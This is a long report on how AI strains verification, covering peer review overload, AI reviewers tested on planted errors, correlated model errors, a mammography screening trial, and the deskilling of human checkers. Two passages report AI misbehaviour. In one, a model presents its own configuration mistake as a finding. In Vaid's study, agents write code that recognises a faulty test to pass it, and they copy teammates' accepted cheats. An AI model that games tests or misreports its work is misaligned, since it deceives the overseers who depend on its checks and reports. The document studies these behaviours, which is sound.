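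It is less clear how much worse the hiring became. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%. They used data from before language models, and they assumed, but did not test, that able workers find it easier to write good proposals. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, but they consider this result preliminary. Newcomers may have lost the most, because they have no reputation score for employers to rely on instead of the letter.

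### Complex prose and good papers

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same change in research. They analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024 and flagged abstracts whose wording suggested help from a language model. After an author's first flagged paper, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on a biology server and 60% on a social science server, relative to similar authors with no flagged papers.

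They then scored how complex the writing was, based on the length of sentences and words. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among flagged papers, those with more complex prose were less likely to. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, showed the same reversal. Referees usually can't tell which papers had help from AI, so complex prose has become weaker evidence of quality for all of them.

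The way the study identifies AI use may account for some of these findings. Kusumegi and colleagues concede that they almost certainly miss authors who heavily edit a model's text. The flagged papers may therefore come mainly from less careful authors, which would explain some of the poor results. Authors who write many papers also have more chances to be flagged, which could exaggerate the rise in output.

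Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, find much less change. In the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, most trends continued after 2022 without a detectable break. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became markedly more frequent and 199 less frequent, but vocabulary did not become significantly more or less varied in any discipline. Computer science papers were becoming more alike in topic and structure well before 2022.

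This is good evidence against the idea that AI has already made scientific writing vague or uniform. It is weaker evidence that effort still filters out bad work, because Bekkerman and colleagues did not measure whether papers were correct. If a model can make a weak paper look like an ordinary one, the filter could disappear without any change in vocabulary or structure.

### More papers for each moderator and area chair

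According to Boboris, arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by an average of about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. If growth had stayed at 10%, the September 2026 figure would have been about 25,000.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it works out better rules and tools. October still set another record, with 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The daily rate rose by only about 1% from September, which has one day fewer. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month of data is too little to tell. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors,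 so a large group can take turns submitting.

Computer science conferences must judge submissions by a fixed date, which makes a shortage of readers easier to see. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, compare the numbers at ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine learning conference. Area chairs weigh the referees' reports on each paper and help decide whether to accept it.

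| Conference | Submissions | Referees | Area chairs | Submissions per area chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 7,262 | 8,950 | 624 | 11.6 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 823 | 14.1 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | 13,640 | 1,393 | 11.2 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1,663 | 13.0 |

ICLR more than doubled its number of referees in the year it began requiring authors to review, so it had more referees per paper than before. The load rose for area chairs, whom the requirement did not cover. Gan and Gan warn that these counts of names don't measure anyone's hours or expertise.

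ICLR has grown much faster since then. *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, gives about 20,000 submissions for ICLR 2026 and 60,000 for ICLR 2027. To keep the load at 14.1 papers per area chair, ICLR 2027 would need more than 4,200 chairs. STOC itself received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years. Its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. It limited each author to five submissions, but STOC's public list still contains 1,665.

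These totals don't show how much of the growth is weak work or how much of it AI caused. ICLR's organisers say that machine learning was growing quickly before AI could do much of the research. Their figures on who submits are more informative. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author qualified to referee. The conference rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by people on its reviewing committee. The organisers say that many papers in this group clearly involved poor or AI-generated content, and that many others were excellent.

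### Cheap production and expensive verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect a similar imbalance throughout the economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time and on how long people must wait to see whether it worked. AI spread first in work that a person can check in seconds, such as chat and short pieces of code. As AI takes on longer tasks, more of the work it produces cheaply is too expensive to check. Firms will often use this work unchecked, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm.

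Suppose three referees each spend a day peer reviewing a paper. If the paper took 60 days to produce, their review adds 5% to the work, but if it took two days, the review takes more time than the paper did. The author benefits from publication but doesn't pay the referees, so has little reason to submit fewer papers. At arXiv, submissions in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

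The argument depends on verification continuing to take a lot of work. Some of it needn't, since software can easily look up whether a cited paper exists. ICLR's organisers distinguish a paper's correctness, which they call mostly objective but often very laborious to check, from its significance, which is a matter of judgement. AI could make correctness much easier to assess even if people continue to judge significance.

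Catalini and colleagues call using AI to check AI a tempting shortcut, and warn that the two may have the same blind spots. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini says this gives a false sense of confidence. Knight and Leveson's programs show that such overlap can be large even between checkers who never communicate. But an imperfect AI checker can still be useful if it catches errors that the available people have no time to look for.

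### Good work that the effort kept out

The effort of writing was a poor filter when it had little to do with the quality of the research. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting AI, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43% on arXiv and by about 89% on the other two servers. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increases ranged from 24% to 46%. Names are only a rough guide to first language, but the difference suggests that writing in English had been a serious obstacle. If a good chemist in Seoul needs twice as long to write a paper as a mediocre one in Boston, the assumption that good work is easier to write up doesn't hold, and the effort required may keep out the better paper.

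Removing that obstacle may help these authors less than it seems to. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on good prose may look at an author's fame or university instead. Employers on Freelancer.com made a similar change.

More papers may also mean more results. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap ties the pace of science to the time its volunteers have, even though a researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that papers done almost entirely by AI, and comparable to those at major theory conferences, are becoming more frequent. ICLR's figures suggest that a strict filter on newcomers would exclude papers good enough to be accepted. By a rough calculation, about one in 12 of the papers it accepted in 2026 had no qualified referee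 among their authors.

AI can take over some of the checking that authors used to do as they wrote. Google offers conference authors a tool that comments on drafts before submission. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from ICML, a third machine learning conference. Of the respondents with theoretical papers, 35% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These are the authors' own judgements, and people who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the responses suggest that authors had missed many gaps while writing.

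The same kind of help for referees has so far made less difference. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, which had over 24,000 papers. In the experiment, letting referees use limited AI assistance had almost no effect on which papers the conference accepted.

### Limits on numbers and tests of understanding

Most of the new rules restore a limit or a cost without examining what the authors know.

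| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| arXiv: two new papers a month per submitter | Limits numbers |
| ICLR: 20 papers per author, and one per new author | Limits numbers |
| STOC: named authors and public submissions | Puts the author's reputation at risk |
| arXiv: penalties for unchecked AI text | Punishes authors who plainly didn't read their own paper |
| STOC: a recorded talk by an author | Tests whether an author can explain the paper |

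A limit on the number of submissions applies equally to careful and careless papers. ICLR's upper limit will also affect very few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. Its limit on new authors affects more, but the organisers acknowledge that it may tempt established researchers to add their names to papers they didn't work on.

The arXiv penalties, announced in May 2026, come closer to testing the author. According to the blog Economist Writing Every Day, they apply to everyone listed on a paper that contains invented references or leftover chatbot remarks. A commentator in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubts that arXiv can police bad submissions on this scale. An author can also delete these traces without understanding anything else in the paper.

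Unlike most editors, STOC's committee worries that a submission may be correct even though its authors can't answer questions about it. It says that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* therefore require a 20- to 30-minute talk on the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. An author must give the talk in person and on camera, though AI may help with the slides. Referees may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

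This test takes time for both authors and reviewers. Watching all 1,665 talks once, at 25 minutes each, would take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. Referees don't have to watch the talks, and the committee expects them to be most useful when someone suspects the authors don't understand their paper. Much of the effect may therefore come from deterrence, since preparing a talk takes effort that submitting an AI-written paper no longer does.

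An author could still learn a script that a model wrote, and nobody can ask questions during a recording. A live interview would be harder to fake but would take more of the referees' time. A clear talk also doesn't prove that a paper is right, because people can sincerely explain a false proof. The rule may also exclude a correct result whose authors can't present it. STOC accepts that risk because its members come to the conference to learn from the speakers.

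The committee calls its rules experiments, and STOC will send authors its decisions in February 2027. To find out whether the talks reveal bad papers as well as bad speakers, the committee could ask one group of referees to rate the talks and another to check the proofs without seeing the talks. If the badly explained papers contained more errors, the talks would be partly replacing the effort of writing as a filter.

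## Trials of AI in the checker's place

Language models have given referees more papers to check, but they can also do some of the checking. Researchers have tested them by planting errors in papers, as medical journals did with human referees, and conferences have tried them on real submissions. A Swedish breast screening programme replaced a human reading with software and counted the cancers that screening then missed.

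### Planted errors for AI reviewers

Early tests were small. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an experiment in which Liu and Shah planted one technical error in each of 13 computer science papers. Language models found seven of the errors.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found the first set too easily, so Litvak made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting information a reader needs to judge the study. The best of eleven systems, a version of GPT-5.5, then caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together they caught 93.

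All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged that some might have been left out. The accounts clerk K also discovered that something was missing, but she had a tax figure that didn't fit, and a cleanly deleted sentence may leave no such clue.

Using all eleven systems would also create a lot of reading. They made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates. Litvak didn't check whether the comments about other problems were right, so the study gives no false-alarm rate.

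Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical. Each system also reviewed an unaltered copy of every paper, which the experiments with human referees had lacked. A mixture of AI judges and automatic calculations then decided which of the problems raised in the unaltered copies were clearly false. These are some of the results for astrophysics:

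| System and instructions | Citation errors found | Numerical errors found | All errors found | False alarms, as a share of problems raised in unaltered papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22.2% | 80.0% | 60.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5, short list of error types | 28.9% | 88.9% | 68.9% | 17.1% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 8.9% | 42.2% | 28.8% | 7.4% |
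| Claude Code, full instructions | 26.7% | 91.1% | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 70.6% | 2.8% |

In machine learning papers, the best system, GPT-5.5 with full instructions, found 81.1% of the errors, and 13% of the problems it raised in unaltered papers were false. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these complaints were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers.

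### Finding what nobody asked for

The effect of the instructions matters most for implicit checks. Zubeldia and colleagues asked Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and download papers, to write a referee report. With a one-sentence prompt, it found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors. A 471-word prompt that named four kinds of error raised this to 53.1%, and full instructions on how to look for them raised it to 61.0%. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models found 12.1% of 145 errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to verify the claims of the paper they were reviewing.

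A typist who queries a damages figure has had no such instructions. The results for the one-sentence prompt are therefore a better guide to what a model would notice incidentally. Even they may be too high, because a request for a referee report invites criticism, while a request to compile a table of authorities does not. Neither benchmark tested whether a model doing some other job would mention an error it came across. GPT-5.5's 60.5% with the one-sentence prompt suggests that the best models need less prompting, and newer models are now available.

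An AI system that can check citations may not do so unless it has to. Claude Code could download cited papers but never did. Skepthical, whose design requires it to read them, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 28.9%. Judge Wingate's rule that staff must print every cited case imposes a similar requirement. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the other models' training had covered that literature well. Even in astrophysics it missed more than half of the citation errors, mainly because it had not selected the relevant claims for checking.

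The human referees in the *BMJ* trial reported about 30% of the major errors, less than half the share that the best models reported, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Neither Litvak nor Zubeldia and colleagues gave their papers to human referees, AI models helped to plant the errors and score the reviews, and human referees may notice more errors than they report. Even so, a good model now probably reports more errors of this kind than a typical referee does, for about 30 cents a paper in Litvak's test. That isn't enough to justify dropping the referee, because Zubeldia and colleagues did not test whether a model can recognise a missing control or an unimportant result.

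### Conferences that added an AI review

Conferences have so far mostly used AI to supplement referees. In a study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI tool commented on referees' reviews, and 27% of the referees who received comments updated their reviews, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). The paper also cites a survey in which 56% of that conference's referees opposed official AI-written reviews.

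AAAI, another large AI conference, introduced such reviews for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system with access to a code interpreter and web search reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review. The AI reviews took less than a day and cost less than $1 a paper. The conference labelled them clearly, left scores out of them and kept all its human referees.

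Authors and committee members then rated the reviews on a five-point scale. They rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. They also considered AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

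The AAAI survey collected opinions from people who chose to respond and could see which reviews came from AI. Only about 2,000 of the 5,834 responses concerned AI reviews. A long list of technical objections may also impress an author who doesn't know how many are right. The survey suggests that AI and human reviewers notice different things, which is a reason to have both. Its larger limitation is that AAAI didn't replace any human referees, so the results can't show how many errors would get through if a conference removed one.

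### A second reading removed in Sweden

The MASAI trial measured the effect of removing a human check. In traditional screening, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In the trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score and two read those with a high score, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

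*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. They then counted *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. Some interval cancers grow after the screening, but radiologists missed others.

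| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The numbers of women come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which also reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If double reading means 200 readings for every 100 women, a 44% cut leaves about 112 readings, so roughly seven women in eight had only one radiologist read their mammogram.

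The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its target, though the result is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found no decline in detection.

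The improvement in sensitivity should be interpreted more cautiously. Based on the published rates, AI-supported screening detected about 75 more cancers than double reading, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Detecting a harmless cancer raises the measured sensitivity without helping the patient. The interval cancer rate avoids this problem because it counts only cancers that doctors diagnosed outside screening. The expert panel thinks the improvement in sensitivity is a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

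The trial also made two changes at once, as hospitals did when they removed the transcriber and added automatic warnings. It removed most second readings and gave the remaining radiologist a risk score and marks on the image. No group had a single reading without AI, so the trial can't show how much protection the second radiologist had provided. It shows that the new arrangement as a whole was about as safe as the old one or safer.

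Since the radiologists could see the software's marks, their readings were not independent of it. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. A mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This worked better than ordinary double reading, but it added the AI as a third reader and didn't save any time.

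MASAI is strong evidence about an explicit check, because the second radiologist's job was to find cancer. If second radiologists had also been noticing mislabelled images or mixed-up records, these outcomes would not show the loss of that incidental check.

### When two models make the same mistake

An organisation that uses one model to draft a document may want another to check it. How well this works depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

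*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of the ones they do make.

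Suppose a model answers a four-option multiple-choice question wrongly, and a second model checks it by answering the question itself. If the checker gets 30% of these questions wrong and picks among the three wrong options at random, it will confirm the mistake 10% of the time. If its wrong answers match the first model's 60% of the time, it will confirm the mistake 18% of the time. The checker will also be wrong in another 12% of cases, but there the two answers differ, so someone has a reason to look.

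Models' errors can overlap more in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14% of the questions. A rule that sends every disagreement to a lawyer would preserve those answers, but whether a firm could afford it depends on how often the models also disagree when the majority is right.

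Showing the first model's answer to the second may make the second a worse checker. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model adopts a wrong answer more readily when the answer resembles mistakes the model itself tends to make. If so, a checker should work out its own answer before it sees the first model's.

The AI reviewers in the planted-error tests overlapped less in the errors they found. Zubeldia and colleagues measured the overlap on astrophysics errors with a correlation that is zero when two systems find the same errors only as often as chance would predict from their detection rates. The correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code with full instructions was 0.27 overall, but about 0.04 for citation errors and for numerical errors. For citations, this is probably because Skepthical read the cited papers while Claude Code relied on its training.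 This suggests that giving the checker a source or method the drafter did not have may matter more than using a checker from a different company.

Litvak's eleven systems were further from independence. If they had missed errors independently at their individual rates, they would all have missed a given error with a probability of about one in 6,500. Together they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors, but seven got past all eleven systems.

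Both tests could still make AI checking look more independent than it is in practice. The researchers planted the errors in these tests, whereas a model drafting a paper makes errors without any sign that something is wrong. A checker with similar training may be especially likely to miss the model's own errors. Ghanem's ratio of the miss rate on the drafter's own errors to the miss rate on planted ones would measure this, but the researchers did not calculate it for either benchmark.

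A checker that is weaker than the drafter can also reject correct work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated less accurate models because it accepted mistakes that it also made. It underrated more accurate ones because it marked their correct answers as wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. An office that uses a cheap model to check an expensive one could introduce errors into good work.

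### Models that prefer their own work

A model may also prefer its own output to better work. Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on tasks from its own daily work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

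Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on tasks from its own daily work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from the previous round of tests, which GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It did not notice its mistake and presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A colleague who had to use the result might have asked why so many answers were blank.

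### After a teammate's cheat is accepted

In the studies of shared errors, each model answered separately. AI agents on a team can also read one another's work, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this can undermine a check even when the checker is accurate.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code specifically to pass a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault, while a cheating one could write code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

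Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's previous code and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The automatic test had let bad work through and also changed how later agents worked. The usual formula for residual error leaves this out because it assumes that missing one error doesn't create others.

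In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it (34%) cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label works as permission, and that the code itself also shows agents how to pass a test that every honest solution failed.

Warnings helped most when they came before acceptance. When an honest agent warned about a cheat that nobody had labelled, 20% of the agents who saw the warning cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

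The results don't apply equally to all models. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often a cheat would arise in an ordinary office.

The experiments suggest that an organisation using one model to check another should keep unchecked work away from other agents. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file stops them from spreading. In the Robodebt scheme, tribunals identified bad debts one at a time while the department kept producing them. A reviewer of AI agents could likewise reject each cheat without stopping more from appearing, if it leaves the rejected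 ones where the next agent will read them.

### Repeating the Swedish trial with documents

The Swedish researchers could tell whether their substitution worked because they had defined the error and most missed cancers that mattered would eventually become known. They also had a comparison group of randomly chosen women who still had double reading. Some checks on documents could meet the same conditions. A fabricated citation is a well-defined error, and anyone with a good legal database can look for the case. Several courts could randomly assign briefs to a clerk or to software for citation checking, then have librarians look up every citation in a sample of briefs from each group.

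Peer review is harder to test this way. AAAI could have given half its papers an AI review in place of one human review, but it would have needed to know which accepted papers were wrong. Readers can't be relied on to find most errors in papers within two years, so AAAI would have had to pay experts to examine a sample closely. For a typist who happens to notice wrong sums, even defining an error is difficult, because nobody can list in advance everything the typist might query. Auditors could compare the final documents with their sources and count errors of every kind, but this would cost much more than looking up citations.

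The trial would also have to be large. Interval cancers affected fewer than two women in 1,000, and the researchers needed almost 106,000 women to rule out a 20% increase. A single law office could run a useful trial for common mistakes, but for rare ones it would have to pool results with many other offices.

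## Whether people who stay as reviewers keep the ability to check

When an organisation gives a check to software, it often keeps a person to review the results and take over if the software fails. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. But as Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. A paralegal who has checked citations by hand for ten years can probably spot a bad one in a list that software has approved, but it is less certain that someone who has only ever approved such lists could.

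### Operators who only watch

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automated the work because they thought operators were unreliable, but still expected them to watch the computer and take over in an emergency.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. An operator who has only watched for several years may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and controlling it takes more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people build it up by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants were relying on former manual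 operators, whose skills later generations would not have. Offices that introduce AI now are in a similar position because most of their reviewers learned to check documents without it.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, some doctors signed dictated notes that still contained the transcriptionist's question marks. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more information, the person can only judge whether those decisions look acceptable.

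### Deferring to the machine

A reviewer who still has the skill may not use it, because of automation bias. Gan and Gan cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which found this bias even in experts and reported that neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

The effect may begin before the AI gives any advice. In one experiment on mammograms, readers detected less when they expected AI support. In another, doctors using AI to look for growths in the bowel moved their eyes less. More practice might restore a faded skill, but it won't necessarily help a reviewer who defers to the AI. Such a reviewer may need to record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer.

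### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence on whether experts keep their skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

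| | Before AI was introduced | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the doctors got AI, their detection rate was no higher than before, whether they were using it that day or not. Comparing only the days with AI to the days without it would still have made the AI look helpful.

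The study can't show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, so colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could have lowered the detection rate, which would also explain why the rate was lower with the AI on. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

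If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so it seems unlikely that they lost much skill in three months. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away, and recorded how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The rates in the three periods were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% among experienced doctors, and 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3% among inexperienced ones. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' rates before and after AI were about the same.

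Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when their unaided detection fell. But the Norwegian result is too imprecise to rule out a lasting loss, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at a single Japanese centre, also found no decline in detection without AI.

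In Poland and Japan, the doctors continued to do about half of their colonoscopies without AI. Even when the AI was on, they had to move the camera and look at the bowel themselves. A clerk who only approves what software has matched gets much less practice, so these studies may be of little help in predicting what would happen to the clerk's skill.

### How a better checker can weaken its backup

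Gan and Gan model an organisation that decides how much human skill to maintain alongside an automated checker. Evidence about whether an item contains an error comes from three sources: what an untrained person could see, what trained staff add, and what the checker adds. The model gives each source a number. If the numbers add up to T, and staff wrongly flag 5% of sound items, the share of errors they detect is

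Φ(√T − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An untrained person contributes 0.25 in each case below. The checker contributes nothing when it fails.

| Checker | Evidence from the checker | Staff skill maintained | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% |
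| Strong | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% |

With the strong checker, T is 16.73 and its square root is 4.09. Subtracting 1.645 leaves 2.445, so detection is Φ(2.445), or 99.3%. When the checker fails, T falls to 0.73 and detection falls to 21.5%.

The formula also shows why the organisation lets the skill decline. Keeping 5.12 units of skill alongside the strong checker would raise detection only from 99.3% to 99.9% while that checker worked, though the skill would matter much more if the checker failed. With the weak checker, cutting skill from 5.12 to 0.48 would reduce detection from 86.8% to about 53%.

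The organisation in this example bears the full consequences of every missed error and knows that skill fades. Over a long period that includes failures, it misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one, so it is right to prefer the strong checker if all errors matter equally. But during failures it misses 41.3% with the strong checker and 23.0% with the weak one. The gap in detection is largest at the start of a failure, at 53 percentage points, and narrows to six after ten periods because the organisation begins retraining at once.

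These figures come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions. Adding the sources together assumes that the staff and the checker don't tend to make the same mistakes. Gan and Gan also accept that some tools make expert judgement more valuable, in which case a better tool would be a reason to maintain more skill. The organisation can only start retraining if it knows that the checker has failed, so it would have no reason to retrain if an AI reviewer silently missed a new kind of error.

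### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation could promise to retrain its staff if the checker fails, but training takes time. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 to detect enough errors without the checker, staff lose a tenth of their skill each period, and new training takes effect four periods after the failure. The existing staff must then cover the period in which the checker fails and the next three. If they start at 1, their skill falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so they are below the requirement after the first period. To have 1 left in the last of the four periods, they must start with

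1/0.9³ = 1.372

or 37% more than the task requires. If they lost a fifth of their skill each period, they would need 1/0.8³, or about 1.95.

The organisation needs a smaller reserve if checking by hand during the failure keeps people in practice, or if trainees are already due to finish training. It may need none if it can stop work until the checker is repaired. It could also tolerate more false alarms. In the example with the strong checker, letting staff wrongly flag 20% of sound items instead of 5% would raise the share of errors they catch at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

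### Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

Some regulators already require people to keep in practice. Gan and Gan describe American rules for airline pilots and for the operators of nuclear reactors:

| | Airline pilots | Reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter |
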